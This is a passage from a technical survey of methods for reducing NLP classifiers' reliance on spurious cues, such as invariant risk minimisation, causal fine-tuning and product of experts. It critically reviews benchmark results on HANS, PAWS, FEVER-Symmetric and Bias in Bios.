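| Product of experts | 84.2 → 83.9 | 69.9 → 72.2 | 85.5 → 85.0 | 60.9 → 61.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.1 → 84.9 | 66.3 → 71.0 | 86.4 → 80.7 | 60.1 → 61.6 |

The gains on HANS are clearer than those on FEVER-Symmetric, which are 4 to 11 pairs. Without retraining, the method also raised the HANS score of a publicly available RoBERTa-large model from 73.1% to 75.1%, with no loss on MultiNLI. But in the hardest cases, most of the errors remain. With product-of-experts training, accuracy on subsequence non-entailments rose only from 13.8% to 19.8%.

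The subtraction can correct only for cues that the chosen features capture. A hypothesis-only model can pick up cues in the hypothesis that nobody has listed, but it cannot detect word overlap, because overlap depends on both sentences. The logistic regression includes overlap as a feature but misses any cue its designers left out.

### Fine-tuning with a hidden source

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, a revised version of a 2024 paper, return to the problem of a hidden confounder. Their example is a sentiment classifier that associates reviews from Amazon with positive labels, then meets mostly negative Amazon reviews after deployment. They state plainly that a hidden confounder alone makes P(y|do(x)) impossible to determine from the data, and they add assumptions to make it possible:

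- The original BERT and a fine-tuned copy provide two views of each text, and what the views share is the text's stable content, C.
- A change of environment affects only a part of the fine-tuned view that has no influence on the label.
- Low-level features Φ, taken from the word-embedding layer, affect the label only through C, although hidden variables may influence both Φ and the label.

Under these assumptions, and some technical conditions for recovering C, the adjusted prediction is

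P(y|do(x)) = Σ_Φ P(y|C, Φ) P(Φ)

The method approximates the sum by combining the text's own C with the Φ of other texts in the same batch, shuffled at random 20 times. The weights therefore do not depend on the text being classified, unlike with Tian and colleagues' dictionary.

The assumptions are strong, and Yu and colleagues call the graph a scaffold for designing the method rather than a literal account of language. The graph also assumes that the text causes the label, whereas under Jin and colleagues' rule a reviewer's sentiment would cause the text.

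In the main test of the Amazon and Yelp example, Yu and colleagues inserted strings such as "amazon.xxx" and "yelp.yyy" after common words. The strings followed the intended association 90% of the time in training and between 10% and 90% of the time in testing. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs. Weight averaging, a general technique that uses no causal model, averages a network's weights from several points in training.

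| Method | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.1 | 64.8 | 51.4 | 37.8 |
| Weight averaging | 91.3 | 80.3 | 69.6 | 58.6 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 90.6 | 80.3 | 70.1 | 59.7 | 49.2 |
| Content C only | 91.1 | 78.9 | 66.8 | 54.6 | 42.3 |
| C and Φ, without shuffling | 90.0 | 71.3 | 52.7 | 34.0 | 15.1 |

Causal fine-tuning gained 11 points over standard fine-tuning at 10%, but its score of 49 is still about what guessing would achieve. It never beat weight averaging by more than two points. That difference was not significant at 70% or 50%, and Yu and colleagues give no test for the larger shifts.

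In another experiment, they attached meaningless suffixes to "the" and "and". Weight averaging scored 59.8 on Amazon reviews at 10%, against 56.4. When they made the cue eight times stronger, both methods scored about 33. Weight averaging's advantage over standard fine-tuning also shrank with more training data and was no longer significant at about 7,000 examples per class.

The ablations suggest that the two views matter. When the method received the fine-tuned view twice, its score at 10% in the Amazon and Yelp test fell to 37.2, almost the same as with standard fine-tuning. The benefit of averaging over Φ is less certain. Leaving Φ out lowered the score by seven points at 10%, but the differences at 70% and 50% were not significant.

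## Dividing training data into environments

Researchers can sometimes detect a shortcut without knowing its cause by comparing parts of the training data. If a cue agrees with the label 90% of the time in one part and 80% in another, it is less likely to be relevant to the task than a feature that is equally reliable in both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* observes that the standard practice of shuffling data discards this information. The handwritten digits in the NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST, a popular dataset derived from it, shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

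### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns a text into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It minimises the total error on the condition that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in each environment separately. For the usual losses, this means that texts with the same features must have the same label probabilities in every environment.

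Checking the condition directly would require finding the best classifier for each environment again whenever Φ changes. The practical version lets Φ produce the label scores itself and adds a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (∂Rₑ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

Rₑ is the average error in environment e, and w is now a number that multiplies all the scores. The objective is the total error plus a penalty, which is λ times a measure of how much rescaling the scores would reduce the error in each environment. The penalty is positive if making every prediction slightly more or less confident would reduce the error in some environment.

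Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested this on a toy version of NLI. The premise and hypothesis are single letters, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters match. They deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the training examples, then appended another letter to each hypothesis as a cue. The cue agreed with the training label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while comparing the two original letters gave the training label 75% of the time in both.

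A classifier that follows the cue in the pooled data gives the indicated label a probability of 0.85, which is too high for one environment and too low for the other. With cross-entropy loss, the two derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087, and the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.015. A classifier that compares the letters assigns a probability of 0.75, which is right in both environments, so its penalty is zero. Its total loss is higher (1.12 against 0.85), so standard training produces the cue-following classifier. The penalised objective is lower for the letter-comparing classifier once λ exceeds about 19.

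The experiment matched this calculation. On test data with the cue reversed and no wrong labels, standard training scored 0% and invariant training 100%. On the training data, they scored 85% and 75% respectively. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports a similar but smaller success with coloured images of digits. When the association between colour and label was reversed, invariant training scored 66.9%, compared with 17.1% for standard training and 73.0% for a model given the images without colour.

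The penalty tests only whether rescaling would help, a weaker condition than the original. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that the practical version can miss the intended invariance even on simple problems.

### How this differs from averaging over strata

Backdoor adjustment allows the relation between text and label to differ between strata, then averages the predictions. Invariant risk minimisation instead trains a model to use features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, so there are no differing predictions to average. Reweighting the environments during training would not make the model favour such features. In the toy example, the cue is right between 80% and 90% of the time under any weighting, so it is always more accurate than comparing the letters. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves a related result, that the solutions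 found by minimising the error in the worst environment also correspond to a weighted average of the environments' errors.

The two methods also need different kinds of groups. The sources in the earlier two-source example would not work as environments. Because their label rates differ, a text with "excellent" is positive with probability 0.90 in source A and 0.37 in source B, and no other grouping of texts by the two words gives equal probabilities in both sources. Sampling each source so that half its texts are positive would make both probabilities 0.70, but the other word would then no longer predict the label in the pooled data, and standard training would be enough.

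If the headings in clinical notes identify the hospital, a single classifier can learn each hospital's label rate and be optimal at every hospital. It then satisfies the invariance condition while still using the shortcut.

Two random halves of a dataset have the same correlations, so comparing them does not show which ones are spurious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* warns that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relationship. Its guarantee for linear models requires more environments as the number of input features grows, although two were often enough in practice.

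### Learning the environments from a model's errors

SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER do not come with suitable environments. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Training for Out-Of-Distribution Natural Language Understanding*, a different team from the one behind causal fine-tuning, construct them automatically:

1. Fine-tune BERT in the ordinary way to get a reference model.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to each environment, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's invariance penalty as large as possible. Do this once for five environments and once for two.
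3. Train a BERT encoder with a separate linear classifier for each of the five environments. Add to the prediction error a penalty on the variance of the classifiers' weights, which pushes them to agree.
4. Freeze the encoder and the five classifiers. Add two classifiers for the coarser partition and train them under the same kind of penalty, now calculated over all seven.
5. For a new text, use the average of the seven classifiers' weights.

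Step 2 maximizes the invariance penalty instead of minimizing it, to find the partition across which the reference model's behavior differs most. The two rounds of training are meant to handle several confounders at once. Steps 3 and 4 use a later variant of the penalty, which Yu and colleagues chose because it is more stable.

They present the method as backdoor adjustment for an unobserved confounder C, with word overlap between premise and hypothesis as an example. But overlap is calculated from the text, so it cannot cause the text, and it fails the part of Pearl's criterion that excludes descendants of X. The learned partition also depends on the label, because the reference model's penalty does. This makes the partition a collider, and conditioning on it can add bias. The final average gives each classifier equal weight, whereas the backdoor formula would weight them by the frequency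 of each environment. This difference matters little if the penalty has made the classifiers nearly identical.

Yu and colleagues inspected the partitions for MultiNLI and found that the five environments differed in how strongly overlap correlated with entailment. The two-environment partition mostly separated easy pairs from hard ones. One hard contradiction pairs "His good-natured face wore an unaccustomed frown of anger" with "He always looked angry". They connect this split to differences between crowd workers. A simpler explanation is that the penalty grows when one environment contains the examples that the reference model gets right and another contains those it gets wrong. Such a split would make both the shortcut and any valid feature that the reference model uses look unstable.

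### Gains on the harder tests

Yu and colleagues tested the method on HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built PAWS to include pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words but differ in meaning. Such pairs are rare in Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a training set of about 400,000 question pairs. Only about 1,000 of its pairs have exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

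A program made the new pairs by swapping words or names of the same type within a sentence, and a language model filtered out unnatural results. People then corrected or rejected the sentences, and five raters judged each pair. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. About a third of the swapped Quora pairs were still paraphrases.

The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT under standard training and under Yu and colleagues' method, averaged over five runs for the latter.

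| Training data | In-distribution, standard | In-distribution, learned environments | Harder test | Standard | Learned environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.5 | 82.3 | HANS | 62.4 | 72.7 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 90.1 | FEVER-Symmetric | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 84.2 | PAWS | 33.5 | 65.0 |

The gains over standard training are large, but earlier debiasing methods had already achieved much of them. The best earlier scores in the comparison were 71.2% on HANS, 68.1% on FEVER-Symmetric and, from product-of-experts training, 58.1% on PAWS. The rise on ordinary FEVER is unusual for a debiasing method. Yu and colleagues suggest that FEVER's test data may differ in distribution from its training data.

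The PAWS result is less impressive than it looks, because only 31.3% of the Quora-based PAWS pairs are paraphrases and a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. Standard BERT's 33.5% is close to the 31.3% it would get by always answering "paraphrase". The new method may therefore have changed many answers to "not a paraphrase" without learning much about word order, and its loss of almost seven points on QQP fits this explanation. With RoBERTa in place of BERT, the method scored 70.2% on PAWS, just above the score for always answering "not a paraphrase". Zhang and colleagues had raised BERT's PAWS accuracy to 85%, with no loss on QQP, by adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data.

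Ablations on MultiNLI show more clearly what the learned partition contributes. All rows except the last use a single round of training with five environments.

| Environments | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 84.5 | 62.4 |
| Random | 84.0 | 62.4 |
| The five genres of MultiNLI | 84.2 | 63.2 |
| Groups with similar word overlap | 83.8 | 65.6 |
| Groups with similar model confidence | 84.0 | 67.7 |
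| Learned partition | 83.9 | 69.9 |
| Learned partitions, five environments and then two | 82.3 | 72.7 |

Random environments did not improve performance on HANS, so the extra classifiers alone do not explain the improvement. Using genres as environments barely improved it, probably because workers wrote hypotheses the same way in every genre, so overlap predicted the label about equally well in each.

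Choosing the number of environments means trading accuracy on HANS against accuracy on MultiNLI. With two environments, a single round of training gave 72.3% on HANS and 79.7% on MultiNLI. With ten, the scores were 63.3% and 84.8%, close to standard training. The large loss on MultiNLI with two environments would be expected if dividing easy examples from hard ones also makes some valid features look unreliable.

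### Choosing checkpoints on the test set

Yu and colleagues used scores on the out-of-distribution test sets to choose which checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) to evaluate. They also set the number of environments after studying HANS results, but kept the same settings for the other two tasks.

Scores on these tests fluctuate a lot, so picking the checkpoint with the best score selects partly for luck. Suppose a model's HANS score varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of three points. The best of ten independent checkpoints would then score about 4.6 points above the average, even if training had stopped improving the model. McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 BERT runs suggest that the real variation can be much larger on some parts of HANS.

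The choice also uses information that a developer would not have. Invariant training is meant to prepare a model for a shift before labelled examples of it are available. A developer who had such examples could add them to the training data, as Zhang and colleagues did. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) calls this kind of model selection "bad practice". It reports that almost all methods for a visual question-answering benchmark whose training and test sets have different answer distributions used the test set to choose a model, because there was no official validation set.

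The ablations make it unlikely that checkpoint selection explains the whole gain on HANS. If Yu and colleagues chose checkpoints the same way for all their variants, random environments had the same advantage and still scored 7.5 points below the learned ones. Comparisons with other methods are less reliable because most of those scores come from other papers. Yu and colleagues also report different figures elsewhere in the paper, 73.3% on HANS and 81.1% on MultiNLI, for what appears to be the same configuration of the full method. A difference of a point or two between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

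### Shortcuts from a label, a confounder or selection

An experiment with constructed environments can show more clearly when the invariance penalty works. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, created shortcuts in three ways:

- For a shortcut created by the label, they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common function words throughout the text. The word matched the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other.
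- For a shortcut created by a confounder, a hidden variable altered some of the training labels and also determined the inserted word. The word matched the hidden variable 99% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- For a shortcut created by selection, they changed no texts but kept mostly examples in which an existing feature went with the label, such as long descriptions of romances and short descriptions of thrillers. These made up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

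In the test data, each shortcut always indicated the wrong label. The tasks were to predict whether an Amazon book review was helpful, which of four topics an AG News article belonged to, and whether an IMDB plot description was for a thriller or a romance. Grunenwald and colleagues left the encoder, a small version of BERT, unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output. The two methods therefore used the same features and differed only in the training objective. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with standard training before each arrow and invariant training after it.

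| Source of the shortcut | Amazon | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounder | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

Invariant training did better in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but it did worse on in-distribution data in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

The confounder results are less certain than the rest. In a separate search for the best λ, standard training outperformed invariant training under confounding on every dataset, at every level of label noise and for every λ tried. Even with the best λ, invariant training was one to three points behind. According to the accompanying text, however, invariant training consistently did better. The search averaged over different strengths of the shortcut, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable,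 but the benefit under confounding evidently depends on details of the set-up.

This shift also differs from the confounding shift that Landeiro and Culotta studied, because the relation between confounder and label stayed fixed and only the relation between the confounder and the inserted word changed. Grunenwald and colleagues state that invariant training systematically fails if the confounder's effect on the label varies between environments, because no stable relation is left to find. Changing label rates cause a similar problem when the label influences the text, as it does in the IMDB task. The experiment avoided this problem by keeping the classes balanced.

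Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the difference between the two training environments. Invariant training did no better than standard training when the environments did not differ. A small difference was often enough for invariant training to start reducing the model's reliance on the shortcut, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

Another test varied the share of wrong training labels, which make the real signal less reliable without weakening the shortcut. Standard training got much worse as this share increased, while invariant training changed little. The main experiments with label-created shortcuts used 20% wrong labels, which favours invariant training. In the search for λ on AG News with these shortcuts, standard training scored 80.7% with no wrong labels, and invariant training scored 73.3% at the λ used in the main experiments. With 20% wrong labels, the scores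 were 41.0% and 80.2%.

### Gender and actors' names

Two further experiments used less artificial cues. Bias in Bios is a dataset of about 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one, such as physician from nurse. They sampled the data so that 99% of the people in one environment, and 80% in the other, had the gender typical of their profession. Everyone in the test data had the less typical gender for their profession.

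Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with standard training to 78.8% with invariant training. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five least similar pairs (from 58.4% to 85.3%), presumably because gender is a more useful cue when the professions are hard to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, however, accuracy rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly below chance. The researchers had deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the training examples so that gender could compete with the strong evidence about profession in the text.

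The other experiment replaced a mention of an actor with "Morgan Freeman" or "Adam Sandler" in 5% of the training film reviews. It put Freeman in positive reviews and Sandler in negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The test included each review in its original form, with the actor matched to its label, and with the other actor. The last two columns show how many percentage points lower accuracy was with the mismatched name than with the original review.

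| Training | Accuracy on all versions | Loss from naming Freeman in negative reviews | Loss from naming Sandler in positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| Invariant, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| Invariant, λ = 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| Invariant, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A stronger penalty reduced the effect of the names on average but eventually lowered accuracy. At λ = 100, naming Sandler made the model more likely to label a positive review correctly, so the model had reversed part of the association instead of ignoring it. The two losses then averaged only 4.9 points, although the loss on negative reviews was 14.8 points. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that no single λ suits both names because the encoder may already associate them with sentiment to different degrees.

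### Cues that people wrote into the data

After their toy example, Dranker and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI with an artificial marker in front of each hypothesis. The marker agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the marker always pointed to a wrong label, the model scored 79.2% with standard training and 83.5% with invariant training. A model trained without markers scored 88.9%, so invariant training made up less than half of the drop. It has had less success with cues that were already in the text.

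For the real cues in SNLI and MultiNLI, they trained a model that saw only the cue, such as the hypothesis without its premise. They used its predictions to sort examples by whether the cue pointed to the right label, a wrong label or no label. They then sampled environments in which 70% and 90% of the cues were right. The table gives accuracy for SNLI and F1 for MultiNLI, with the result of standard training before each arrow and the result of invariant training after it.

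| Test pairs | SNLI, cues in the hypothesis | MultiNLI, word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Cue points to the right label | 97.4 → 91.4 | 96.7 → 95.4 |
| No clear cue | 84.5 → 82.6 | 85.2 → 83.8 |
| Cue points to a wrong label | 62.6 → 65.1 | 62.7 → 64.1 |

The gains on misleading pairs are small, and the gain for overlap is well within the variation between training runs. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because SNLI's annotators agreed less often about the misleading pairs. On HANS, invariant training did worse than standard training. Yu and colleagues reported a much larger gain on HANS, but they used learned environments, a different penalty and checkpoints chosen on HANS itself, so comparing the two results does not show the effect of any one of these.

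Dranker and colleagues found that invariant training was most likely to help when most examples contained the cue, the cue was strong and the training set was large. With less data, some runs fell to near-chance accuracy even on the training environments. A model that ignores its input can satisfy the invariance penalty, and the error term does not always prevent training from producing such a model.

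Grunenwald and colleagues' main experiments largely met these conditions. Each shortcut covered nearly all the training texts, and the training sets had 70,000 to about 101,000 examples. When only 5% of reviews contained a substituted actor, the best gain in overall accuracy was 0.6 points. They also cite WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, on which invariant training had no consistent advantage.

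Their frozen encoder may also have helped. A linear classifier has few ways to satisfy the penalty, but a fully fine-tuned network might satisfy it while still relying on the shortcut. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that the method can fail badly in the nonlinear case unless the test data are similar enough to the training data.

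## Finding shortcuts automatically and testing whether models use them

Invariant training can weaken a shortcut without identifying the cue behind it. *UNMASK*, by Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava (August 2026), identifies the cues first. A language model writes candidate cues as small programs, and the researchers use statistical tests to select those that correlate with a label. A classifier may ignore a correlation in its training data, so the researchers then edit the cues out of real examples to test whether a trained classifier relies on them.

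### Proposing and testing a cue

For MultiNLI, the procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without the labels, and proposes surface patterns that recur. For each pattern it writes a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair, for example by checking whether the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise.
2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compares each program with its description, and GPT-4o corrects the faulty ones. Once the near-duplicates are gone, 172 of the 625 proposals remain.
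3. Fisher's exact test compares each cue with each label. A cue has to pass on 70% of the pairs and again on the other 30%. The ten highest-scoring cues go forward.
4. The researchers take pairs that contain a cue but do not have its usual label. They check whether the classifier still predicts that label more often than it does when the cue is absent.
5. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the cue while keeping the label. The program confirms that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the original label. The cue counts as used if the classifier's probability for the cue's label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

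With 172 cues and three labels there are 516 tests, and about 26 would pass at the 5% level by chance. The third step therefore corrects for multiple tests and requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5. For instance, negation words occur in 32% of contradictory hypotheses and about 14% of the others, so the odds are 0.46 and 0.16, and their ratio is about 2.9. Mutual-information scores for single words could also find this cue, but they could not find one based on a length ratio or a condition on both sentences.

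The table lists the ten cues. The third column shows the share of the label's examples that contain the cue. The fourth shows how much the label's probability falls on average when an edit removes the cue, and these figures are apparently for BERT.

| Cue | Label and odds ratio | Share | Fall (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment, 3.5 | 88.5% | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
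| Over half the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment, 3.2 | 38.7% | 13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment, 3.1 | 26.2% | 11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction, 2.9 | 31.6% | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in just one sentence | Contradiction, 5.6 | 6.4% | 8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral, 3.3 | 9.1% | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
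| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction, 5.4 | 4.2% | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction, 3.4 | 2.0% | 6.7 | Yes | No |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction, 8.1 | 1.6% | 10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction, 10.0 | 1.0% | 7.4 | No | No |

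The tests confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same results in all three training runs of each model. Many of the cues are variants of the same shortcut, since three of the ten measure word overlap and six concern negation or absolute words. For about $10 in model fees, the method mostly rediscovered what Gururangan and McCoy had found by hand.

Ravuru and Srivastava have poor evidence for their claim that neither model exploits the last cue, which they use as their example of a strong but unexploited correlation. They had only 27 edited pairs, and they calculated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured. The average fall of 7.4 points is also about as large as the fall for some confirmed cues, so BERT may well use this one too.

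RoBERTa is a better example. It was given exactly the same edits as BERT, and for three cues its average change stayed below three points in every run. The cues are still hard to separate, because any pair with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis also satisfies the general negation cue, which RoBERTa does use. RoBERTa apparently responds to some negated hypotheses and not others, and the programs may not divide them the way the model does.

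### What else an edit changes

One contradiction example in the data concerns temples in Nepal. The hypothesis says that no Hindu or Buddhist temple there can be a pagoda because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed this to say that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown", and it removed the word "all" twice from the premise. The edit removed four of the ten cues at once, so the change in the prediction does not isolate the effect of any one cue. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this and treat the measured fall as an upper bound on each cue's own effect. That holds only if none of the other changes pushed the prediction the opposite way.

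The edited hypothesis is also still negative. The program for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so it counted the cue as removed. If BERT has learned something about negation in general, an edit like this one will understate how much BERT relies on negation.

A larger problem is that the correct answer for every edited pair is the cue's usual label. BERT normally gives that label a high probability on such pairs, so almost any change to the text will lower it. Removing word overlap from an entailment pair means paraphrasing much of it, and a paraphrase can be harder to classify even for a model that ignores overlap. Edits that reword a pair but keep the cue would show how much of the drop comes from rewording alone.

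Some edits also change the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half of them from MultiNLI, and judged that five of the 50 MultiNLI edits had not clearly kept their label, such as one that changed "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the labels changed, a perfect classifier's probability for the old label would fall by up to ten percentage points on average, which is as large as many of the falls in the table. But these cases were borderline, and RoBERTa's small changes on three cues suggest that faulty edits do not explain all of BERT's changes on the same text.

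### Cues that belong to the task

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the method on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. Every cue it found consisted of sentiment words such as "superb" or "terrible". Five cues in SST-2 and eight in IMDB were common enough to test, and BERT used none of them. The average change was 0.3 points for SST-2 and 0.7 points for IMDB.

The researchers expected this result because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. That explains why the words are not spurious, but the test is meant to show whether the model uses them, and it would be surprising if a sentiment classifier ignored "terrible". More likely, the edits expressed each review's sentiment in other words, and the reviews contained plenty of other evidence of it. When the researchers erased the directions for these cues from BERT's internal representation, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%,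 which suggests that the model does depend on what such words convey.

By contrast, both models used all ten cues that the method found in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. Most of the cues were words for race, religion and sexual orientation. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. But insults are as relevant to toxicity as "terrible" is to a bad review. The edits can therefore show that a model responds to a cue, but someone who understands the task still has to decide whether the model should use it.

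### Product of experts

Once a cue has a name, there are several ways to train a classifier that relies on it less. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a simple model that sees only the biased features, such as the amount of word overlap. They then train the main model as one half of a pair, whose joint prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

where p holds the main model's label probabilities and b the biased model's. Only the main model learns at this stage, and it makes the predictions at test time on its own.

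Suppose the biased model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each because the hypothesis contains "nobody", while the main model gives all three labels equal probability. The joint probability of "contradiction" is then 0.9. If that label is correct, the loss is only 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main model alone, so learning the cue would reduce the loss very little. If "entailment" is correct, its joint probability is 0.05 and the loss is 3.0, so the main model learns most from counterexamples to the cue.

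The product is justified if the biased features and the rest of the text are independent once the label is fixed. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | text) ∝ p(y | rest of the text) × p(y | biased features) / p(y)

so the main model should learn the first factor. Clark and colleagues leave out p(y), which makes no difference when the labels are equally common, as they are in MultiNLI.

They also tested what happens when independence fails. They put a token that usually revealed the label at the start of each hypothesis, and a second token at the end to mark the cases where the first was random. The main model learned to cancel the biased model's influence in those cases. It gave the label suggested by the random token an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it 33%. When the main model instead set the biased model's weight, the average rose to 34.5%. However, the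 main model sometimes gave the biased model no weight and learned the bias itself.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, from April 2026, uses a method simpler than the usual product of experts. It divides each SNLI example's weight by c^1.5, where c is the highest probability that a hypothesis-only model gives to any label. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, and agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

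The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%, but only the lower figure is consistent with its 45.0% agreement with the main model. If the hypothesis-only model were right on 57.7% of pairs and the main model on 89.1%, both would be right, and therefore agree, on at least 46.8%. With the lower figure, a perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model on 45.8% of pairs, so 45.0% looks like a good result. Oddly, the weighting takes no account of whether the confident guess was correct, so it also reduces the weight of the counterexamples that a product of experts would emphasise. The comparison of different weighting strengths is a simulation.

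### Inverse-probability weighting as stratification

Inverse-probability weighting gives each example a weight of 1/(K × P(s|y)), where P(s|y) is the share of examples with label y that have feature value s, and K is the number of feature values. Zhou and Zhu (2025) derive this formula in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* by treating the training set as an incomplete sample from a balanced one. Their counts for a MultiNLI training set show how the weighting works.

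| Label | Negation | Pairs | Share of the label | Weight | Weighted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Yes | 11,158 | 16.3% | 3.08 | 34,328 |
| Contradiction | No | 57,498 | 83.7% | 0.60 | 34,328 |
| Entailment | Yes | 1,521 | 2.2% | 22.65 | 34,449 |
| Entailment | No | 67,376 | 97.8% | 0.51 | 34,449 |
| Neutral | Yes | 1,992 | 2.9% | 17.22 | 34,311 |
| Neutral | No | 66,630 | 97.1% | 0.51 | 34,311 |

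Weighting reduces the share of contradictions among pairs with a negation word from 76% to one third, so negation by itself no longer predicts the label. Stratification gives the same training objective. It computes the average loss in each of the six groups, averages the two groups within each label, and combines the resulting label averages, weighted by label frequency.

Makar and colleagues' weights, P(y)P(z)/P(y, z), do the same thing with a different mix of strata. They keep negation at its overall frequency of 7.1% instead of raising it to 50%, so a negated entailment gets a weight of 3.2 and a negated contradiction gets 0.44. These weights average losses using P(z), the same frequencies that backdoor adjustment uses to average predictions.

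The milder weights are less sensitive to labeling errors. In the table, 1,521 pairs carry half the total weight of the entailments, and each counts 44 times as much as an entailment without negation, so a few wrong labels among them could seriously distort training. Weights had little effect in an experiment by Clark and colleagues, who added a token that almost always ruled out one label. Their biased model then gave the correct answer a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so weights based on that probability were almost uniform.

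Often nobody has recorded which examples contain the cue. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses a model's errors in place of that record. It trains one model in the ordinary way, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Zhou and Zhu likewise treat correctly classified examples as the common group within each label and misclassified examples as the rare one. Some misclassified examples will just be hard or mislabelled, and these get more weight too.

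They also train their BERT classifier with a penalty that makes its last-layer features less correlated with one another. They then retrain the last layer with the weights and an extra term that favours features whose removal would make the correct label less likely. They call these features causal, but the removal happens inside the network, and a shortcut that helps the model on its training data would pass the same test. The method therefore relies on the weights to distinguish shortcuts from causal features.

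An experiment on restaurant reviews fits this reading. Worst-group accuracy was 85.0% with standard training, 85.8% with the causal term alone, and 88.7% with the causal term, decorrelation penalty and weights combined. Replacing the weights with those from another error-based scheme gave 89.2%. These results come from a single run.

### Retraining the last layer and erasing directions

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes refitting only the final layer after standard training, using a smaller dataset in which every group is equally common. The method relies on the finding that networks that use a shortcut have usually learned the relevant features too, but weight them badly. However, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, observe that networks can discard useful attributes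 before the last layer, and they got better results by retraining on features from all layers.

Balancing groups normally requires someone to label each example for the cue. *UNMASK* avoids this by running its own programs over the training data. It subsamples the groups for each confirmed cue to equal size and pools them.

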